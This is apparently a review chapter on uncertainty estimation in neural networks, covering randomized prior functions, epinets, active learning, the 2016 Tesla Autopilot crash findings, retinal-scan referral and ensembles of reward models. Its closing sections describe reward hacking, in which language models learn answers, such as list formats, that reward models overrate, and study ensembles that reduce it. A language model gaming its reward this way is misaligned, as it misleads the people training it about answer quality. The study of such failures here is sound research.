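The bootstrap contributed little to these results. Training every head on all the data worked as well as training each on a random share, so Osband and colleagues used all the data for every head on Atari to save computation. This made the agent a deep ensemble with shared lower layers. Two of Osband's co-authors, Pritzel and Blundell, also co-wrote the deep ensembles paper later that year.

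### Randomized prior functions

An ensemble may learn too much agreement from a world without rewards. If an agent has only ever received zero, all its networks can learn to predict zero everywhere, and no resampling of zeros will create a reason to explore. Osband and colleagues fixed this in 2018 by adding to each trained network $f_k$ a second random network $p_k$ that never changes. The algorithm is short:

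1. Give each member its own noisy or resampled copy of the data.
2. Draw a random network $p_k$ and freeze it.
3. Train $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k+p_k$ fits the data.
4. Predict with the sum.

Where there are data, the trained part cancels the random part. Elsewhere the random part survives, and the members disagree.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact draws from the posterior. In a model with one weight, a standard Gaussian prior and $N$ measurements $y_i$ of noise variance 1, each member draws $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and noisy copies $\tilde y_i\sim\mathcal N(y_i,1)$. It then chooses $\theta$ to minimize

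$$\sum_{i=1}^N(\tilde y_i-\tilde\theta-\theta)^2+\theta^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a total weight of

$$\tilde\theta+\theta=\frac{\tilde\theta+\sum_i\tilde y_i}{N+1}.$$

Its mean is $\sum_i y_i/(N+1)$, the posterior mean. The numerator is a sum of $N+1$ independent terms, each with variance 1, so the variance of the whole expression is $1/(N+1)$, which is exactly the posterior variance. This match with the posterior is not guaranteed for neural networks.

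The same paper identifies a fault in most attempts to use variational inference with DQN. Let the uncertain value of the next state be $Y\sim\mathcal N(\mu_Y,\sigma_Y^2)$, and train the current estimate $X\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ on squared error with independent draws of the two. The expected loss is

$$(\mu-\mu_Y)^2+\sigma^2+\sigma_Y^2,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=0$. An agent may be unsure whether the next room is worth 3 or 7 and still be certain that the door leading to it is worth 5. Members of an ensemble avoid this because each one learns from its own target. A member that values the room at 7 also values the door at 7, so the disagreement passes back along the path. Osband and colleagues concede that the lemma may say little more than that squared loss is wrong for this purpose.

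They tested the priors on a harder chain, where each step to the right carries a small penalty and only moving right at every step earns a reward. Random exploration of a 60-step chain would take about $2^{60}$ episodes, or a billion billion. Ensembles of 20 networks with random priors solved such chains in a time that grew roughly as the cube of the length. Ensembles without priors did not scale, and neither did dropout, whatever its rate. Pulling each network's weights towards their random starting values instead helped little, although that method is equally exact in the linear case.

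In a second task, an agent had to swing up a pole on a cart. It received a small penalty for every movement and a reward only when the pole was balanced. Only the agent with priors scored above zero. When the scale of the prior was small, the agent settled on staying still, and when it was large, the agent took longer to learn. The priors also made a critical difference in Montezuma's Revenge, though this result rests on only three runs per setting.

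### Joint predictions

These results raised the question of what a benchmark should measure to predict good decisions. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, argue for *joint* predictions, which assign a probability to every combination of several outcomes. The right joint forecast for two tosses of the pound coin gives each of the four combinations 0.25. For the dollar coin it gives 0.5 to two heads and 0.5 to two tails. A forecaster who treats the dollar coin's tosses as independent gives the right probabilities for single tosses, but has a log loss $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats higher than the right joint forecast on each pair.

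In their other example, a service recommends two films to a viewer of unknown taste. It can choose two films that each please half of all viewers, with every viewer liking exactly one of them, or two milder films that each please 62%. Ranking films one at a time selects the milder pair, which leaves a viewer with nothing to enjoy about 13% of the time, while joint prediction selects the first pair, which almost never fails. Wen and colleagues also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a joint forecast has an expected KL divergence $d$ from the exact one, decisions based on it lose at most $\sqrt{2d}$ of expected reward. No such bound holds for forecasts of single outcomes when the reward depends on several.

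*The Neural Testbed* applies this to neural networks. A random network generates small two-class problems, so the true probabilities are known, and each method trains on the same examples. The table gives each method's KL divergence from the true probabilities for one label and for ten labels at once.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | One label | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
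| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| MC dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The three main rival methods score almost the same as one ordinary network in every column. Random priors improve only the joint forecasts. Langevin sampling, which approaches the exact posterior, performs best but takes far more computation. The data come from random networks of the same kind as the priors, which favours methods that use such priors. On real datasets, *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) also found that methods nearly tied when predicting single labels but differed greatly when predicting labels jointly.

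Ensembles with priors still need many networks. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, replaced them with an *epinet*, a small network attached to an ordinary one. The output for input $x$ is

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^L(\phi(x),z)+\sigma^P(\phi(x),z),$$

where $\mu$ is the ordinary network, $\phi(x)$ its last features, $\sigma^L$ a small trained network and $\sigma^P$ a fixed random one. The *epistemic index* $z$ is a list of random numbers, and each draw of it plays the part of one ensemble member. The large network runs only once per input.

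On ImageNet, an epinet on a trained residual network had a much better joint log-loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer weights than two of those networks. Adding the epinet barely changed the classification error or the ordinary log-loss, so it is no substitute for an ensemble when the goal is one good probability per image. The advantage in joint log-loss also appears in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), which compares epinets with a residual network and ensembles.

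*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tested whether these scores predict how well agents make decisions. Its agents chose among 1,000 actions for 50,000 steps. Across methods and random seeds, performance had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of joint predictions on the testbed and −0.01 with the quality of single predictions. This contrast is less decisive than it looks, because the methods had nearly tied on single predictions after tuning, which left little variation to correlate with performance, and because the data come from only six methods.

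The direct comparison is stronger evidence. It used a suite of reinforcement learning problems designed by other criteria. Plain ensembles and dropout behaved much like a single network, and only epinets and ensembles with priors consistently solved the large exploration tasks. Epinets matched large ensembles with a small fraction of the computation, but they were sensitive to the scale of the prior.

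Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models. In 2024 Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues used Thompson sampling with an epistemic neural network to choose which pairs of answers to show to human raters. The model reached a given quality with far fewer ratings than with passive collection. In 2026 Venkatkrishna and colleagues used IVON to explore in a similar way, with small gains in mathematics.

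### Choosing which examples to label

In *active learning*, a network trains on a few labelled examples and then scores a large pool of unlabelled ones. People label the highest-scoring examples, and the cycle repeats. In 2011, Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed BALD, which scores each example by the mutual information between its label and the network's weights. This is the epistemic part of the predictive entropy. BALD favours examples for which plausible networks make different predictions, rather than those for which they all make similarly uncertain predictions.

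In 2017, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, by Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, applied BALD to image classifiers, using dropout passes in place of posterior samples. They started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added ten at a time. The table shows how many labels each selection rule needed.

| Rule for choosing images | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest top probability | 120 | 295 |
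| Mutual information (BALD) | 145 | 335 |
| Highest entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

All three uncertainty rules beat random choice by a wide margin. The simplest one, which does not separate noise from epistemic uncertainty, did best. MNIST has few ambiguous digits, so nearly all the uncertainty there is epistemic and separating the two doesn't help.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the opposite conditions in their 2021 work on feature density, using a pool with 60 deliberately ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. Selecting by entropy wasted labels on the ambiguous digits, while selecting by an ensemble's mutual information or by the density of a single network's features found the useful ones. An epistemic estimate is therefore more or less useful depending on how much noise the pool contains.

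In *The Power of Ensembles for Active Learning in Image Classification* (2018), William Beluch and colleagues compared dropout with ensembles. Ensembles chose better images to label on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 12,200 labels. They also did better on a collection of eye scans in which most patients were healthy, partly because they picked out more of the rare diseased cases. Beluch and colleagues concluded that dropout did worse because its masks reduce each sampled network's capacity and because the sampled networks are less diverse than separately trained ones.

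### Redundant batches

Retraining after every label is impractical, so people usually label examples in batches. Choosing the ten highest-scoring examples can yield ten near-copies of the same image. Andreas Kirsch, Joost van Amersfoort and Yarin Gal addressed this in 2019 with *BatchBALD*, which scores a batch by the mutual information between its labels, taken jointly, and the model's weights.

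When a batch contains two copies of an image for which half the networks predict 90:10 and half predict 10:90, BALD adds their scores of 0.368 nats each to get 0.74. The joint mutual information is only 0.51 nats, because the first label already reveals much of what the second would. The second copy therefore adds only 0.15 nats, and any unrelated image with a score above 0.15 is a better choice.

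BatchBALD builds its batch one image at a time, adding the one that raises the joint score most. When Kirsch and colleagues tested batches of ten on a version of MNIST with every digit repeated three times, plain BALD did worse than random choice, but BatchBALD did not. The joint score takes a lot of computation because ten images with ten classes have ten billion possible label combinations, which the program has to sample. Kirsch and others later reported that adding random noise to the individual scores before picking the top ones worked about as well, with hardly any extra computation.

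### How far the gains hold

Later studies found smaller and less reliable gains. Prateek Munjal and colleagues reported in 2020 that under identical training conditions active learning methods had no consistent advantage over random choice, and that with strong regularization the advantage was marginal or absent. They compared well-trained networks on standard image sets, so the result mainly shows that better training could also produce much of the earlier benefit. Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues found in 2021 that a range of active learning methods did no better than random choice when used to train models to answer questions about images. The methods tended to select groups of examples that the models could not learn, such as questions that require reading text in the picture.

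Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues objected in 2023 to using mutual information to choose examples, because it rewards information about the weights whether or not anyone needs it. In the two-weight model, uncertainty is largest at the input $(1,-1)$, so BALD would select that input. If every future input is $(1,1)$, measuring there is useless, because the predictions at the two inputs are uncorrelated under the posterior. Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed scoring each example by how much its label would reduce the uncertainty of predictions on the inputs that matter. This did better than BALD when the pool contained many irrelevant classes.

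A newer use of uncertainty estimates is choosing which data people should label for language models. In 2024 Luckeciano Melo and colleagues selected which pairs of answers people should compare when training a model of human preferences. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone produced redundant pairs, but adding a term for variety cut the number of comparisons by a third to two thirds.

Active learning with a trained ensemble may miss the label it needs. In Young's hidden coin toss (2026), the eight networks nearly agreed at input 1, so an active learner that scored inputs by how much the networks disagreed would almost never ask for a label there.

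### Agreement with the shift benchmarks

Ensembles do better than dropout in active learning, as they did in the 2019 comparison, but the ranking changes in exploration. Plain ensembles had no advantage over single networks on the testbed or the hard exploration tasks until random priors were added. Random weights in the last layer hardly helped on corrupted photographs in 2019, yet exact regression on the last layer was among the best neural methods in the bandit comparison. One likely reason is that a bandit's contexts usually keep coming from the same source, so the features stay reliable.

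The shift benchmarks score averaged predictions, whereas exploration and active learning depend on knowing where the plausible functions differ. In the two-weight model, the exact posterior implies that the difference between the weights should be measured next. Mean-field inference is equally uncertain about the sum and the difference, so it gives no reason to measure one before the other. An ensemble trained with weight decay has no uncertainty about either, which implies that no more data is needed.

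## Accidents, medical referral and the safety case for uncertainty

From 2016, researchers also promoted uncertainty estimates as a safety measure, arguing that a system with a good estimate of its own chance of error could stop, or call a person, before it did harm. They relied on memorable accidents to make this case, and almost nobody measured how much harm the estimates prevented.

### The argument in 2016 and 2017

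*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists robustness to distributional change as one of five research problems about accidents. A model used on a different distribution from the one it was trained on should often still perform well. When it performs badly, it should detect this and act cautiously or ask for help. One of the paper's examples is a wrong diagnosis made so confidently that nobody flags it for inspection. Another is a program that overloads a power grid because it is wrongly sure that a region lacks power.

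Amodei and colleagues saw weaknesses in the standard remedies. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's weight by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, which measures how common such an input is in use relative to training. If night-time photographs make up 1% of the training data and 50% of the photographs in use, each one counts 50 times, so half of the estimate rests on 1% of the data. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Nobody can check this without labels from the new setting, so the method can fail unnoticed. Amodei and colleagues thought Osband's bootstrapped networks were worth studying as a way to estimate errors on new data. They also warned that detecting a problem is not enough, since there may be no time to ask a person. They proposed experiments on these questions but reported none.

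In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) proposed using uncertainty estimates to reduce the danger from ordinary classifiers whose mistakes can harm people. One example was a scan reader whose answer may be a guess when the scan is unusual. Others were self-driving cars, power plants and automated trading. He suggested passing uncertain inputs to a person or to a slower, more elaborate model, but did not measure how many accidents this would avoid.

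Kendall and Gal opened their 2017 paper on computer vision with two failures. In the first, in May 2016, a driver died while using an assisted driving system that, by their account, had mistaken the white side of a trailer for bright sky. In the second, an image classifier labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Kendall and Gal wrote that if the systems had assigned high uncertainty to these errors, they might have been able to make better decisions and "likely avoid disaster".

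### Passing uncertainty through a self-driving system

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes how a self-driving car might use such estimates. In the car's software, a perception component finds objects, a prediction component forecasts their movements, and a decision component then steers and brakes. If the perception component passes on only the most probable label for an object, the later components cannot take into account how uncertain that label is.

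In one hypothetical case, a car approaches a junction and its perception component gives only a 30% probability that an oncoming car is in the turning lane, when in fact it is. Suppose that cars in the turning lane cut across 20% of the time and other cars do so once in 10,000 times. If the component passes on its probabilities, the estimated risk of a crossing is 6%. If it passes on only the likelier label, "not in the turning lane", the estimate is 0.01%. If every crossing causes a crash, and a crash is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the expected harm of driving on equals that of 60 needless stops at the 6% risk and a tenth of one at the 0.01% risk, so the car brakes only if the component passes on its probabilities.

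McAllister and colleagues did not test this experimentally. They listed unsolved problems, such as how to feed uncertain inputs to a prediction component in real time. They also doubted that ensemble uncertainties from different components would combine meaningfully, and offered dropout as a practical Bayesian method. Their objection to ensembles is weak, because they suggested passing on samples of perception's output, and an ensemble's members can supply those as easily as dropout masks can.

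### What investigators found in Florida

McAllister and colleagues, Kendall and Gal, and Gal's thesis all give the same explanation for the 2016 crash and cite the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) never mentions a bright sky. That explanation came from the car's manufacturer, Tesla, which wrote in a blog post quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer "against a brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported this as a camera's failure to tell the trailer from the sky, which is close to the researchers' version.

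NHTSA explained that the car was designed to brake automatically only when its camera and radar both detected a target. The camera system classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, and the side of a trailer was not a valid target. Tesla had built the radar to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. None of the companies NHTSA asked had designed automatic brakes for crossing traffic up to the 2016 model year. In track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path.

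The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its own findings eight months later in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Investigators found no record that the car had detected the truck. The images they recovered came from an unrelated event, so they could not check what the camera had captured. A witness said that sun glare was not a problem. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that the system's design contributed by allowing him to disengage for long periods. Autopilot detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was active.

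A better uncertainty estimate might have saved him, but only if it had risen when the trailer appeared and the car had acted on it without waiting for radar confirmation. Engineers would also have had to accept false alarms, which the makers of these systems had worked to avoid. If a camera takes 30 frames a second, an alarm that is wrong on one frame in 10,000 goes off falsely about every five and a half minutes.

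The driver would then have had to respond in time. He had received seven visual warnings to hold the wheel and six chimes on that trip, and the louder second chime never sounded, so he did react to warnings. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. At 74 miles per hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard needs about 130 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in roughly four seconds at that speed. But the witness saw the car come over the crest before the truck began its turn, so the margin was shorter than 10.4 seconds.

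The NTSB's recommendations did not depend on uncertainty estimates. It asked manufacturers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on other roads, even though the car had the map data to tell them apart. The NTSB also asked for a better way to measure the driver's attention than force on the steering wheel.

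There is even less evidence that uncertainty estimates would have stopped Google's photo service from applying the offensive label. If few of the training photographs showed dark-skinned people, every member of an ensemble trained on them could have made the same confident mistake. Google stopped using the label altogether. This also accounts for some mistakes being much worse than others, since even a small chance of applying that label is too high.

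### Referring uncertain eye scans

Medical screening provided better evidence, because researchers could count the errors that an uncertainty estimate helped catch. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and doctors grade it from photographs. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained a dropout network on 35,126 such photographs and tested it on 53,576 others from the same collection. For each photograph, they measured the standard deviation of the predicted probability of disease over many dropout passes. They then set aside the photographs with the highest values, as if referring them to a doctor, and scored the network on the rest.

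The table shows the AUROC (AUC for short) for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. "Mild" means the network had to detect mild or worse disease, and "moderate" means moderate or worse.

| Network, test images and task | All images kept | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own network, same collection, mild | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Own network, same collection, moderate | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
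| Own network, Messidor, mild | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Own network, Messidor, moderate | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| Contest network, same collection, moderate | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

Leibig and colleagues also tested referral on Messidor, a public set of 1,200 images they had not used in training, and it helped as much there as on the original collection. Dropout also beat the ordinary softmax probability and a Gaussian process. They did not test referral based on disagreement within a deep ensemble.

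In the mild task, referring a fifth of the images raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to about 90%. That fifth contained nearly two fifths of the errors, but more than 4,000 remained among the images that no doctor would have reviewed. A better classifier can improve results as much as referral (last row of the table). The contest network, which combined photographs of both eyes, reached 0.947 on the moderate task without referring any images. Leibig and colleagues' own network had to refer a fifth of the images to match it.

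No doctor graded the referred images in the experiment, so the study did not measure the accuracy of the model and doctor together. Leibig and colleagues also found that how the uncertainty estimates responded to unfamiliar images depended on the task. Good results on Messidor, another set of retinal photographs, do not guarantee that the model will report high uncertainty when an image shows something else entirely.

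Filos and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, made the referral test a benchmark for several methods. They used the same collection and trained networks to detect moderate or worse disease. When each method referred half of the images, an ensemble of dropout networks had the highest AUC, about 0.88, compared with about 0.85 for an ordinary network. Without referral, both scored about 0.82. Plain dropout and deep ensembles were so close behind that their order means little. Mean-field variational inference, which often did well on the small regression datasets, scored lower. Gal co-authored both this study and the next.

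Filos and colleagues also included images from India, taken with different equipment in a different population. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band and colleagues, 2021) kept this test and added another, in which networks trained on at most moderate disease had to classify severe cases. No method won every test, although ensembles of dropout networks were usually among the best. On the Indian images, an ordinary network separated diseased from healthy eyes well, but referring the half of the images with the most uncertain predictions lowered its AUC on the rest. On images like those it was trained on, the same step raised the AUC. The network's accuracy therefore held up better in the new population than its uncertainty estimates did.

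*Conformal prediction*, a newer approach to the same screening problem, uses held-out labelled images to choose how many grades to list for each new patient, so that the list is guaranteed to contain the true grade at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* applies it to retinal grading because dropout and other approximate Bayesian methods offer no such guarantee. The standard guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those in the held-out set, so it can fail at a hospital with a different camera.

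### Ensembles of reward models

AI safety researchers later applied the idea to training language models. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, which is a form of *reward hacking*. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had suggested that a system learning from predicted rewards should give them less weight where the prediction is uncertain. Developers can estimate that uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ.

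In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues compared ways of combining the scores of five reward models. One rule takes the lowest score, and another subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The invented scores below show how the rules behave with three models.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
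| Bad answer that two models overrate | 6, 5, −1 | 3.3 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Bad answer that all three overrate | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The cautious rules reject the answer on which the models disagree, but no rule rejects the one that they all overrate.

Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules almost eliminated reward hacking when a program picked the best of many sampled answers, and improved the final result by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced reward hacking, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it. These results held when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. However, the experiment used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, so it could not detect mistakes that the larger model shared with the small ones.

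In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues studied the mistakes that ensemble members share. Reward models that performed equally well on familiar data gave very different rewards to the answers that language models produced in training, and ensembles reduced reward hacking. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, which fits Seligmann and colleagues' suspicion that shared pretrained weights limit disagreement. Some reward hacking still remained in every ensemble. For example, language models learned to write answers as lists because all the reward models favoured that format. Separate pretraining also takes far more computation than separate fine-tuning. In 2024 Alexandre Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models into one model, which scores an answer in a single pass but provides no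 measure of disagreement.

### Shifts that leave the inputs unchanged

Researchers are still working on the 2016 problem. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of shift with safety problems, so that methods for one can be used for the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) restates Amodei and colleagues' distinction between a system that has the wrong goal and one that has the right goal but behaves unreliably in new conditions. It adds that a difference between training and use does not by itself show that a system has failed, so an alarm that responds to every unfamiliar input will often be wrong.

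The same work also notes that the relation between inputs and labels can change while the inputs look the same. If eye clinics adopted a stricter definition of moderate disease, the photographs would not change. An ensemble trained on the old grades would keep applying the old definition, just as confidently and with as much agreement among its members. Only new labels from doctors would reveal the error.
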